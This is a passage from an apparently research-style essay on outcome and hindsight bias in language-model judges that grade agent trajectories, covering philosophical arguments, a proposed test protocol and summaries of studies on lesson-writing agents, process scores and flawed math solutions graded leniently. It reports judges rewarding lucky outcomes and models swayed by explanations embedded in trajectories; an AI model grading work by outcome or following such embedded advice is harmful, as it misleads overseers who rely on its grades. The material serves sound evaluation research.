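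He illustrates the size of the fair adjustment with an experiment. An urn contains either 75 red balls and 25 black ones or the reverse, depending on a fair coin flip. Group 1 privately sees one ball drawn from the urn, which is then put back. If the ball was red, Group 1 should be 75% confident that the urn is mostly red, and if it was black, 25% confident. Group 2 knows that Group 1 saw a ball but doesn't know its colour, so Group 2 should think Group 1 is equally likely to be 75% or 25% confident.

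Then both groups see a second ball, and it is red. Group 2 should now be 75% confident that the urn is mostly red. The chance that Group 1's private ball was also red is therefore 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%, up from 50%.

On average, then, Group 2 should think that Group 1 was about 56% confident in a mostly red urn before the second ball appeared (0.625 × 75% + 0.375 × 25%). That is 6 points more than Group 2 would have said earlier. In this example, the fair adjustment is only a quarter of the 25-point rise in Group 2's own confidence, but someone with hindsight bias would tend to assume that Group 1 had known all along what Group 2 knows now. If Group 2 finds out that the private ball was black, it knows that Group 1's confidence should have been 25%, whatever colour came later.

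This argument weakens some of the evidence for bias in people. In the drawbridge experiment, far more people faulted the city when they knew about the flood. But the city had built the bridge and operated it for several months, so readers could reasonably have thought that it knew more than they did about what might get caught underneath. Sanchirico suggests that some of the harsher verdicts may therefore have been justified. He also warns that if jurors give too little weight to the legitimate inference from a bad result, their bias may make up for that, and removing only the bias could make their verdicts worse.

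His conditions hold much less often for a language-model agent than for a defendant, because nearly everything the agent learned about the task is in its trajectory, which a judge can read. But developers sometimes shorten a long trajectory or remove the agent's reasoning before the judge sees it, and the agent may know something from its training that never appears in the text. In those cases a failure can be fair evidence about the missing part, although the judge would usually learn more from reading any text that was cut.

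### When the judge is unsure what the evidence meant

A further philosophical objection is that even a judge that has read everything the agent read should sometimes change its assessment when it learns the result.

Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, agrees that the truth of a prediction doesn't change how well the earlier evidence supported it. But when a judge is unsure how strong that support was, the result helps her estimate it. In his example, someone has raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but cannot remember how to write one step of the statistical formula. One version gives exposed people a 99.9% chance of cancer, the other gives 0.1%, and she thinks each equally likely to be right. When she learns that an exposed person got the cancer, she should become more confident in the version that gave 99.9%, and therefore more confident that the data had strongly supported a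 prediction of cancer before the result was known.

In *Rationality in Hindsight*, Bronfman argues that a failed prediction is some evidence that it was unreasonable to make it. An event is more likely to happen if the evidence really supported expecting it than if it did not, so when the event fails to happen, the claim that the evidence supported it should lose some credibility. Bronfman uses a coin example to answer the common objection that evidence is sometimes misleading and the prediction was merely unlucky. If a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, a run of ten heads is possible with the fair coin but still makes it less likely that the coin is fair.

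The coin example also shows that one result may be weak evidence. Someone who starts out 99% sure that the coin is fair should still be 98% sure after one head. After ten heads, they should be about 9% sure.

Suppose that the log contains thousands of raw entries instead of two percentages. After reading them, the judge is 80% sure that they show a 10% failure rate for A, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it miscounted and the rate is 50%. B's rate is clearly 40%. If A then fails, the judge should raise the chance that it miscounted from 20% to 0.10 / (0.08 + 0.10), or about 56%. The failure has given it an unbiased reason to doubt that choosing A was sound.

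The best response is to remove the uncertainty. A short program can count the entries, and once the judge knows that the log gives 10%, the failure provides no further evidence about the log. Bronfman allows an exception for someone who was already certain what the evidence supported, since no result can change that person's view. He doubts that many cases qualify, because people can always make errors in reasoning, but a log that states both rates comes close.

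Hedden does not claim that hindsight bias is always rational. People can revise their estimates further than the evidence warrants, or revise them because they want to feel that they knew all along. His argument also does little to defend outcome bias when the odds are explicit. Readers who are told that 8% of patients die from an operation, or that a man is choosing between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, don't have to work out the odds from complicated evidence.

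### When the recorded odds were wrong

A more practical objection is that the log may be wrong. A tool can break or change after someone measures its failure rate, and a failed call may be the first sign that it has.

A tool's failure can be evidence that the tool has broken, but this matters mainly for what the agent should do next. Suppose that tool A normally fails 10% of the time, as the log states, but there is a 5% chance that it has broken and now fails 90% of the time. Each failure makes it more likely that A has broken, as long as failures are independent given whether A is working or broken.

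| Failures of A so far | Chance that A has broken | Chance that A fails next time | Better choice next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14% | A |
| 1 | 32% | 36% | A, narrowly |
| 2 in a row | 81% | 75% | B |

B still fails 40% of the time, so the agent should try A again after one failure and switch to B after two. Choosing A was sound the first two times, even though both calls failed, but choosing it again after two failures would be unsound. A judge that reads the steps in order can reach all three verdicts if it uses each failure only to assess the choices that came after it.

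Baron and Hershey made the same distinction with their decks of cards. A draw from the ordinary deck gives no information about the next one, but a draw from the mystery deck does. If every mix of red and black seemed equally likely at first, a red card raises the chance of red on the next draw to about two thirds, and a black card lowers it to about a third. This information can only help with later, similar decisions, so it doesn't make the first draw a better or worse choice.

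An agent can still be at fault for trusting a bad log. If the log was a year old, or a message had announced an update to the tool, the judge should mark the agent down for ignoring that warning, even if A happened to work. Baron and Hershey point out that arguments such as "the decision maker should have gathered more information" are equally valid after a good result and a bad one, but a bad result makes them easier to notice. A judge that criticizes the old log only when a run fails is choosing which faults to look for based on the result.

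### Moral luck

The objections so far rely on the result as a source of information. Another objection is that results can affect how much blame someone deserves even when they reveal nothing new. Philosophers call this moral luck, after two 1970s papers by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025) describes a conflict between the principle that people can be morally judged only for what they control and the way people assign blame. People blame a murderer more than someone who fired the same shot but missed because the victim happened to trip, and American criminal law punishes murder more severely than attempted murder. In another of the entry's cases, two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked. Both drivers' brakes fail, but only one has a child in the way. If it is right to blame that driver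 more, then letting the result affect the verdict is not always a mistake.

The examples that make moral luck persuasive usually include a fault, such as the forgotten brakes or the attempt to kill. When a dog runs in front of one of two careful drivers, people are reluctant to blame that driver more than the other. An agent that picks tool A is like the careful driver, so even someone who believes in moral luck has little reason to penalize the choice of A when A fails. At most, moral luck would justify treating the choice of B more harshly after a failure than after a success.

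Some philosophers accept that results matter but deny that they affect the degree of blame. According to the encyclopedia, Norvin Richards and Michael Zimmerman hold that luck can affect what a person is responsible for. A murderer is responsible for a death and someone who tries to kill and fails is not, though both may be equally blameworthy. Similarly, an agent can contribute to a bad result without choosing badly. If an agent's sound choice deletes a customer's files, the company may owe the customer compensation, but the agent doesn't need a lower grade for the choice.

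Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, argues that the blame someone deserves does not depend at all on lucky or unlucky results. He claims that a proper account of responsibility, which includes a duty to find things out, can explain the cases that seem to require moral luck. On this view, a judge should ask whether the agent checked what it ought to have checked, which the judge can usually tell from the trajectory.

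Baron and Hershey accept that there are often practical reasons to punish people more for worse consequences. It is usually hard to know what someone knew, and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. A simple rule may also set a clearer precedent. The first reason is much weaker when the judge has a full record of what the agent read.

For someone designing a judge, the strongest reply is that blame in training makes an action less likely, whether or not anyone deserves it. Penalizing A after an unlucky failure pushes the agent away from the better tool, and a theory of what the agent deserves would not make that useful. Nagel's deeper worry is that luck also shapes people's characters and circumstances, and so leaves nothing they can fairly be blamed for. This doesn't affect the grade either, because the judge decides whether a choice was sound by comparing it with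 the other choices available on the same information, and it can do that without knowing whether the agent could have chosen otherwise.

### What the judge may use

| Question | Evidence the judge may use | When the result counts |
|---|---|---|
| Was the choice sound? | What the agent had read by that step, what it should have checked, its reasoning, and general knowledge of the odds that it could have had | Only when the judge cannot see the choice or the agent's information or reasoning, or cannot work out what the evidence supported, and only by the amount that Bayes' rule allows |
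| Did the choice contribute to the result? | The whole trajectory, including later steps, and what would probably have happened after a different choice | Always |
| Should the agent act differently next time? | The verdict on soundness, together with everything that anyone has learned since | As one more observation of the odds, which may be too weak on its own to change the choice |

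## Testing whether model judges penalize sound but unlucky decisions

To find out if a judge penalizes bad luck, a tester needs runs whose result should not affect the grade. The two-tool example provides them, as long as the judge can read both the log of success rates and the agent's call. Runs from real work rarely allow such a clean comparison, because failed runs usually differ from successful ones in many other ways.

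### How to run the test

The method is Baron and Hershey's, with a model in the student's place.

1. Write a scenario with a task, two tools that cost the same, and a log that gives each tool's success rate and states that failures are independent of one another.
2. Write two versions of the agent's run up to the call. In one the agent reads the log and picks the better tool, A. In the other it picks the worse tool, B.
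3. Give each version three endings. The tool succeeds, or it fails with a passing error such as a timeout, or the record stops right after the call. This makes six versions of the scenario.
4. Show the judge one version at a time, each in a new session, so that it cannot compare endings.
5. Ask how good the choice of tool was, given what the agent could know when it made it, on a scale from 0 to 100. In another session, ask how likely that call was to fail, judging from the log alone.
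6. Compare the answers within each scenario, and average the differences over many scenarios.

Because every run is paired with every ending, no feature of a run can correlate with its ending. A tester who can use only one ending per scenario should choose it at random, which removes the correlation on average but requires more scenarios.

Suppose that a judge's average grades come out like this (the numbers are invented).

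| Choice | No result | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A (sound) | 80 | 84 | 62 |
| Tool B (unsound) | 35 | 50 | 28 |

A failure lowers the sound choice's score by 18 points and a success raises it by only 4, so this judge mostly penalizes bad luck. It also gives the unsound choice 15 extra points for a lucky success. Without the no-result column, a tester would see the same 22-point gap between success and failure for both tools and would miss that it comes mostly from the failure penalty for A and mostly from the success bonus for B. On average, the judge still scores an unlucky A (62) above a lucky B (50), but the tester should also count the scenarios where that order reverses, because in those the judge scores the worse tool higher.

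The probability question has a known right answer, unlike the questions Fischhoff asked about his war stories. If the log gives A a 10% failure rate, the judge should answer 10% for all three endings. Comparing this answer with the grade separates hindsight bias from outcome bias.

The sentence about independent failures matters mainly for this second question, because without it a judge could reasonably suspect a broken tool and raise its estimate. The grade for the choice should be the same with or without that sentence.

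If the judge will assign GOOD or BAD labels in deployment, the tester should collect those labels as well as grades, because a small shift in the grade can change the label.

### Controls and sample size

A judge that gives every choice 70 points would show no outcome bias, so the test also needs the unsound versions. A lack of outcome bias is meaningful only if the judge scores A clearly above B.

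A judge can also make the opposite mistake and ignore results that are informative. To check for this, the tester can hide which tool the agent called and tell the judge that the agent picks each tool equally often. If tool A fails 10% of the time and tool B fails 40% of the time, a failure should raise the judge's probability that the agent picked B from 50% to 80%. A judge that still answers 50% has learned to disregard results without considering whether they are informative.

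Another control is needed because a record that ends with an error message is longer than one that stops after the call, and the length or tone of the ending might affect the grade by itself. Some of the no-result versions should therefore end with an irrelevant message of about the same length, such as a notice about the weather or a change to the office hours.

The sample size should be the number of scenarios, since asking a model the same question a hundred times shows how it judges that scenario but very little about how it would judge another. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, a study of how models assign responsibility in medical cases, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) found that individual models often gave their most common answer in a majority of trials.

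The rarer the error, the more scenarios the tester needs. Suppose the tester counts the scenarios in which the judge labels a sound choice GOOD when shown no result and BAD when shown a failure. If label changes in either direction were equally likely, six changes would all go the same way only about 3% of the time (2 × 1/64), so six changes in one direction and none in the other are the fewest that meet the usual 5% standard for evidence. For a 90% chance of seeing six, the tester needs about 90 scenarios if the judge makes the error in 10% of them, about 300 if it does so in 3%, and more than 900 if it does so in 1%.

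These figures assume a judge that otherwise gives consistent answers. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, simulated a related experiment with 256 scenarios before running it. The planned analysis detected a true effect of 10 percentage points in 96.8% of the simulations when answers seldom differed for unrelated reasons, but in only 56.3% when such differences were more common. A tester can estimate this noise by having the judge grade a few cases twice.

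Zero errors in 256 scenarios are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.4%, calculated by the method that Nakayashiki used.

### Legal blame in the models of 2023

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave Kneer and Skoczeń's cases to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b. All four are several generations old, and the researchers told them to answer with numbers without explaining their reasoning. The results therefore aren't a reliable basis for predicting what a current judge will do.

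In the first experiment, each model read a case and estimated the probability of a bad outcome. It then learned whether the outcome had been bad or neutral and, with its earlier estimates still in the conversation, answered six questions at once. The questions covered the objective probability of the bad outcome, the reasons the person in the story had to expect it, recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment.

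GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 answered all six questions differently depending on the ending. The effects ranged from d = 1.43 to d = 5.97, while the largest among Kneer and Skoczeń's human participants was d = 0.83. Gemini Pro showed a significant difference only on the two probability questions (d = 3.00 and 2.70), but just 28 of its 100 answers were usable. The models gave new estimates that fitted the ending even though they could see their earlier ones.

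The models' answers varied much less than people's (an average standard deviation of 0.88 against 1.62), which raises the models' d because d measures a shift relative to the spread of the answers. A model that shifted exactly as far as people did would have a d almost twice as large. Dividing the largest model effect by the same factor still leaves it above 3, about four times the largest human effect, so low variation probably explains only part of the gap between models and people. A test of a current judge should report the shift in points on the scale as well as d.

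Llama 2's estimates differed between the two groups (d = 0.60) before it had learned any ending, when both groups had read the same text, so the ending cannot explain that difference. Almeida and colleagues had to discard 46 of its 100 answers because of their format, which may have made the two groups no longer comparable.

The second experiment gave each model both endings before it answered. When people see both endings, the result affects their judgments much less, except their judgments of blame and punishment, but the models' sensitivity to the result changed in different directions.

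| Model | Effect of showing both endings together |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No significant difference in probability, recklessness or negligence. Blame and punishment remained higher after the bad ending |
| Gemini Pro | No significant difference on those four questions, or on blame and punishment (27 usable answers) |
| Claude 2.1 | Smaller but still large effects on the person's reasons, recklessness and negligence. Larger effects on blame (d from 4.47 to 6.37) and punishment (from 2.86 to 5.62) |
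| Llama 2 Chat 70b | Larger effects on everything except the person's reasons |

A judge that sees both endings in one session may infer that its two answers should match, so the test may reveal little about how it behaves on single runs. GPT-4, for instance, put the objective probability at 50% for both endings in all 99 of its usable answers.

GPT-4's pattern also shows why the wording of the grading question matters. It assigned the same probability and similar negligence to both people but still blamed the unlucky one more. Someone who believes in moral luck would call that consistent, since blame is different from a grade for the decision. Kneer and Skoczeń's cases also don't give the odds, so a bad outcome could fairly raise a reader's estimate of them a little, though hardly enough to explain effects this large. Neither problem arises when the log includes the odds and the question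 is only about the choice.

### Later evidence from medicine

Almeida and colleagues tested stories with one added sentence about the ending. A judge of agents more often sees a long record in which later events shed light on earlier ones, as they do in medical records. Matsuura and colleagues studied the medical case in *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (2026). According to Nakayashiki's summary, they found that models' judgments shift with hindsight when the models see a complete clinical timeline.

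A shift of this kind is harder to interpret than one in the two-tool test. A laboratory result from Thursday may be evidence about what was wrong with the patient on Tuesday, so a model that reads it should change its diagnosis. The model would show hindsight bias if it concluded from that result that the doctor should have made the new diagnosis on Tuesday. Researchers need to ask about the diagnosis and the doctor's decision separately, because a changed diagnosis alone doesn't show whether the model is biased or using the evidence well.

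*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of how models make decisions along a patient's treatment, detects hindsight by labeling each piece of evidence with a random four-character code. A model that cites the code of an item dated after the decision has used hindsight, because it couldn't have guessed the code. Counting these citations gives a lower bound, since a model can rely on later evidence without citing it. In the two-tool test, the error message could carry such a code, and if a judge quoted it when explaining why the choice was poor, that would show its grade relied on the error message.

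The text of a case can also hint at the outcome before stating it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) audits how benchmark builders turn hospital records into test cases, looking for such hints. Someone who summarizes a patient's first day while knowing the final diagnosis will tend to include the symptoms that turned out to matter. The same thing can happen when a tester asks a model to write a failed run from beginning to end, because the model may include small signs of carelessness in the early steps. Testers can avoid this by writing the scenario first and changing only the last message, and a simple text comparison can confirm that the versions are otherwise identical.

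Hosseini and colleagues also use medical cases, but they test 12 models, much newer than Almeida's, from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families. In each case, two patients need the same scarce treatment, and one has a habit, such as smoking or heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. Depending on the version, this patient knew the risks, could easily have found out about them, or had no access to the information. When the patient was uninformed, models lowered their ratings of responsibility more than people did.

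That is encouraging for anyone who wants a judge to grade decisions by what the decision maker knew, but the study didn't test outcome bias, because the patient fell ill in every version. Models were much less likely than people to say that a patient was "at fault" for going without treatment, even in the same scenario where they had rated the patient's responsibility, so a tester should try more than one wording. The models also agreed with people about who was responsible for the habit (averages of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale), but mostly chose at random who got the treatment. A model's rating of a decision may therefore be a poor guide to how the model would use that rating. A tester could also ask whether the model would let the decision maker choose again, as Baron and Hershey asked students about the other student in their fifth experiment.

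### Lessons written after bad luck

Nakayashiki's October 2026 experiment is the closest thing to the two-tool test on current models. It concerns agents that write lessons from their past runs and read them before the next one. If a sound choice fails by chance, the agent might write a lesson against it and let the bad luck influence its later decisions.

Nakayashiki built 256 small worlds, each with a recurring task such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each world had two interchangeable tools that cost the same, and a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. The gap was always too wide for a single new result to change which tool was better. In one example, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the other in 145 of 240 (60.4%). One more failure would lower the better tool's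 rate only to 83.8%.

In the first of the experiment's two stages, a model read a scripted run in which an agent had consulted the log and called one of the tools. Nakayashiki had assigned the result of the call, and every failure was a temporary error. The model then wrote a lesson, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published system for storing what agents learn. ReasoningBank has separate instructions for successful and failed runs, and the one for failed runs includes the words "reflect and think why the trajectory failed".

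In the second stage, a fresh session of the same model had to name the tool it would call first in the next run. It was given the full log, a line stating the previous run's result, and one note. The note was either the lesson from that run or one of three controls: the lesson written from the opposite result, an irrelevant fact about the task, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Sessions given the irrelevant fact had the same log and result as those given the lesson, so a difference between their choices had to come from the lesson.

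Nakayashiki publicly registered the analysis before making any of the model calls included in it, and collected 90,084 valid answers from 11 models. Models given a lesson written after the better tool failed by chance chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% both for models given an irrelevant note and for models given a lesson written after a success.

Readers who knew only that the better tool had just failed picked the worse one in just 0.4% of cases, so one bad result alone hardly moved them. They picked the worse tool more often when they also had a lesson written from that failure. The same lessons led to the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases when readers learned that the previous run had succeeded, so the effect came from the lesson and the reported failure together. No reader saw a lesson without a report of the previous result, so the experiment cannot show whether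 a lesson alone would have done harm. Nakayashiki also did not test a note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect could come from reading about the failure twice.

Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to work, readers with the lesson chose it again 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for readers with the irrelevant note. This is reassuring, but the case was very easy because the log contained clear evidence against any lesson favouring the worse tool. The scripted agents' explanations may also have contributed, since the agent that chose well cited reliability and the one that chose badly gave no reason.

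In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. Relative to the irrelevant note and to what happened after successes, the lessons raised the share of bad choices by 4.2 percentage points in those worlds and by 18.1 points in the others. Without the statement, a reader could suspect that the tool was still broken, so switching might be defensible. The 4.2-point increase is harder to justify because the statement removed the only good reason to switch.

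### Differences between models, and two rewritten instructions

The results vary widely around the average. This table gives the share of readers who chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance. The first column of figures is for lessons written with the original instruction, the next two are for lessons written after Nakayashiki changed it, and the last is for the irrelevant note.

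| Model | Lesson, original instruction | Lesson, with a note on decision quality | Lesson, one instruction for both results | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
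| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

By the registered criteria, the chance result influenced the next decision in the first six models. For the other five, the analysis could rule out an effect as large as 10 points. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna probably still had a small effect, and Haiku's classification depended on a single answer whose stated reason contradicted the tool it named. These results for individual models are exploratory, and each comes from one day of calls through one provider.

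The lessons show how the error arises. In one world, where failures were independent according to the log, a build tool with 155 successes in 180 runs failed. In the lesson it wrote afterward, Grok 4.7 advised against choosing a tool from long-run averages alone and called the historical success rate a "weak tie-break". The next reader switched to a tool that had worked in 119 of 180 runs. When given the irrelevant note instead, the same model chose the better tool and correctly explained that the failure had no bearing on the next run.

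This lesson criticizes a sound method because of one unlucky result, as a judge with outcome bias would. In another world, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a more reasonable lesson, which advised that if one backup tool fails, the model should try the other before giving up on the run. That lesson was defensible, but the next reader mistakenly applied it to a new run in which nothing had yet failed. Nakayashiki didn't measure how often each kind of error occurred. Because each model read only its own lessons, the experiment also can't show whether Qwen is bad at writing lessons or bad at reading them.

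Claude Opus 5.5 judged well, writing after one such failure that the agent's choice had been sound and that a failure in about one run in eight was "expected variance".

Kimi K3 followed the bare order to use the worse tool in 0 of 1,024 cases and Grok 4.7 in 4, but their own lessons swayed both models in more than a tenth of the failures caused by chance. An explanation can influence a model that ignores an unexplained command. A designer who tests only whether a judge resists instructions planted in a trajectory would miss this weakness.

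The first change to the instruction added three sentences. They told the writer to judge the decision by what was known before the result, said that a single result does not prove a decision right or wrong, and allowed advice to act differently only if the decision had been unsound. This cut the average rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second change replaced the separate instructions for success and failure with a single neutral one, and invited the writer to say if nothing needed to change. The rate fell to 3.1%.

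The second change looks better, but it altered two things at once, and Nakayashiki ran no test comparing it with the first. Neither change helped Mistral Large 4. Qwen 3.8 Max barely responded to the three sentences but responded strongly to the neutral instruction. Nakayashiki suggests a plausible explanation, but did not test it. The original failure instruction may assume that somebody made a mistake, and removing that assumption may do more than warning against it. A judge asked which step caused a failure is in a similar position to the lesson writer, because the question doesn't allow the answer that every step was sound.

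Both changes carry a risk that the experiment could not measure. Every failure in it was temporary, so "change nothing" was always good advice after a sound choice. But a broken tool also produces a first failure, and a writer with the new instruction might ignore that failure.

Language models did most of the work on the study, including designing it, analysing the results and drafting the paper. Claude Opus 5.5 did the largest share, and it is one of the three models with no errors in the table. The scoring was mechanical and counted only which tool the reader named, and the records are public, so there was little room for favouritism. But no outside human has reviewed the paper, and nobody has repeated the experiment.

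### From lessons to grades

Nakayashiki's experiment measures how a lesson affects a later choice. It never asks a model to rate a step, so it cannot show that model judges rate sound but unlucky steps as bad. A model might write a harmless lesson about a run but give the run's key step a low grade, or it might grade the step fairly but write advice that a careless reader misapplies, as Qwen seems to have done.

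A direct repetition of Baron and Hershey's experiment on current models would settle more. It would state the odds, vary the result and ask for a rating of the decision. Nakayashiki's review of related work mentions no such study, but the search behind it was not systematic and targeted a different design, so one may exist. For now, the case that current model judges have outcome bias rests on related evidence: the large effects in models from 2023 on questions about legal blame, and the lessons of 2026.

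The missing experiment would be cheap, because Nakayashiki has published the worlds and the scripted runs. A tester could replace the request for a lesson with the two questions about soundness and probability, and add versions in which the record stops after the call. The tester could also give the agent that picks the worse tool a stated reason, so that the judge doesn't mark it down just for not explaining its choice. Six versions of 256 worlds, with the two questions asked in separate sessions, would take 3,072 calls per judge. At the average price Nakayashiki paid for a lesson, about 0.7 cents, those calls would cost roughly $22.

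## How knowing the final result changes a model's grades for the work behind it

The failures in Nakayashiki's experiment happened by chance, but the result of most finished work is some evidence of how well the agent worked. When a judge changes a grade after learning such a result, it is hard to tell whether the new grade reflects a better understanding of the work or just the result.

### What a judge gains from learning the verdict

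*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 1,255 trajectories from 158 programming tasks. In each task, an agent had to write a regression test for a known bug, meaning a test that fails while the bug exists and passes once it is fixed. The agent could run its test on the faulty code but never saw the fix.

Afterwards the researchers ran each submitted test once on the faulty code. The outcome is the visible verdict, which any developer could obtain before a fix exists. The test may run and fail, run and pass, or not run at all. A test that fails here could still be useless, because it may fail for a reason unrelated to the bug.

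The researchers therefore checked the tests again with material the agent never saw. To meet the sealed endpoint, as they call this check, a test had to pass after they applied the real fix, pass again in a repeat run, and still fail after an unrelated change to the code. Only 208 of the submitted tests, 16.6% of all runs, met it.

The open model Qwen3-32B served as the judge. It read each trajectory and rated the quality of the work from 1 to 5 on five points, and the average was its process score. Yan and colleagues used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well these scores separated good tests from bad ones. The AUC is the probability that the judge scored a randomly chosen run that met the sealed endpoint higher than a randomly chosen run that did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

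The model, the rubric and the trajectories were the same in all four conditions, which differed only in the evidence that the judge received.

| What the judge read | AUC | Change from the trajectory alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The trajectory alone | 0.728 | |
| The trajectory and the real fix | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to +0.043) |
| The trajectory and the visible verdict | 0.831 | +0.103 (+0.061 to +0.149) |
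| The trajectory without the tools' outputs | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to +0.050) |

Only outcome disclosure made a measurable difference. The judge that knew the verdict seems much better at assessing the work, but the verdict alone is very informative. All 208 good tests were among the 722 that ran and failed on the faulty code. Ranking the runs only by whether the test ran and failed, without reading any trajectories, would place each good test above 533 of the 1,047 other runs and level with the remaining 514. That gives an AUC of (533 + 514/2) / 1,047, or about 0.75, slightly better than the blind judge's AUC after reading everything.

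A developer already has the verdict, so a process score is useful only if it adds information that the verdict lacks. Yan and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the sealed endpoint from the verdict and resource measures such as the run's length and duration. Adding the blind judge's score raised the model's AUC by 0.050, and adding the informed judge's score raised it by 0.056. The informed judge's advantage of 0.103 almost disappeared once the statistical model included the verdict separately, so most of that advantage came from the verdict. When the model also included the blind score and could combine it freely with the verdict, the informed score added nothing measurable (−0.005 to +0.027).

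The sealed endpoint makes this comparison possible. If the researchers had checked the scores against the visible verdict, a judge could have earned a near-perfect AUC by copying it. The sealed endpoint also let them look only at the 722 tests that shared the same verdict, where copying is useless. The blind judge's score still helped predict the endpoint in this group, where 42.0% of tests with an above-median score met it, against 17.2% of the rest.

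The informed judge may have been right to use the verdict, since a test that doesn't run is a bad test. But the judge's score is not independent information about the process, so a developer who adds it to a reward for the outcome counts the outcome twice.

Yan and colleagues had expected that showing a judge the real fix would be more dangerous, because the judge could check the test against it. Qwen3-32B may not have been able to tell, just by reading, how a test would behave on the repaired code. A stronger judge might be able to, so this result is weaker evidence that reference solutions are harmless than it appears from the table.

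The value of the blind score also depended on the judge's size. Blind scores from four smaller judges in the same family added nothing measurable beyond the verdict and the cost. One of these judges reasoned before answering, but learning the verdict still raised its AUC by 0.071. Even the contribution of Qwen3-32B's blind score fell from 0.050 to 0.020 when the researchers gave the statistical model eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read and how often it had run a test. All the judges were fairly small open models, and 91% of the good tests came from two software projects, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other work.

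### Right answers reached by bad reasoning

A judge can know the result without being told if it can work it out itself. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* with mathematics problems, which most current models can solve easily.

The researchers took correct solutions and spoiled the reasoning without changing the final answer. They deleted a necessary step, shuffled the steps, removed a fact from the question that the solution relied on, or had a model write a circular argument that merely asserted the answer. This produced 1,001 flawed solutions with right answers. For comparison, they used 861 sound solutions with right answers and 861 flawed solutions with wrong ones.

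The set contains no sound solutions with wrong answers, because valid reasoning from the facts in a mathematics problem leads to the right answer. The experiment therefore tests whether a judge excuses flawed solutions that reach the right answer, but it cannot test whether a judge penalizes sound work for a bad outcome.

Judges graded each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant flawless. Their instructions were to grade the reasoning strictly, and included examples of shuffled steps and invented facts that deserved low marks. Sun and colleagues counted a grade as accurate if a sound solution received a 3 or a flawed one received a lower grade.

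| Judge | Sound reasoning, right answer | Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | Flawed reasoning, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine reasoning models | at least 90.5% | at least 97.4% | 25.2% to 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model trained to score steps | 79.3% | 93.8% | 67.8% |
| 195 people | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1 did worst at grading flawed solutions with right answers, Claude Fable 5 did best, and GPT-5 scored 51.6%. Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself. The human graders had an easier selection of problems, so their scores are not directly comparable with the models', but their accuracy fell much less when a right answer accompanied bad reasoning.

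Sun and colleagues attribute the models' errors to what they call answer confirmation bias. The judge often solves the problem, finds that its answer matches the solution's, and then grades the steps too leniently. In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the solution gives the distance between the stops without using the 15 miles. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the missing step but excused it, assuming that the student had done the subtraction mentally.

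This evidence has two weaknesses. A few of the flaws in the solutions are debatable, and a teacher might well agree with GPT-5.4's assessment that the order of one scrambled solution was not ideal but its logic was fine. The solutions with wrong answers also contained other kinds of mistakes, such as arithmetic slips, so accuracy fell partly because some flaws are easier to spot than others.

In a further experiment, researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted as valid and increased the final answer by one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them. The steps were just as flawed before the change, so the correct answer had apparently led the models to accept them. Some of the rejections may instead be fair objections that the new number doesn't follow from the line before it. But a judge that had checked each step would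 probably not have accepted the original solution.

Even Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model trained specifically to score each step of a solution, caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer but only 67.8% of those that ended in a right one. It counted a solution as flawed if any step scored below 0.5. It caught 91% of the circular arguments but only 49% of the solutions with a missing step. Two other process reward models and JEV did no better overall, and the weakest of the four caught 41.6%.

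Sun and colleagues suggest two possible causes but tested neither. The first is that a step that depends on a missing one can look correct by itself, so a model that pays little attention to the earlier steps will accept it. The second is the way developers often label training data. They have a language model continue a solution many times from a given step, then label the step with the share of continuations that reach the right answer. When a capable model repairs a bad step and reaches the right answer, the bad step gets a good label. The final answer would then influence the judge's standards through its training data.

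### Faulty steps behind an acceptable result

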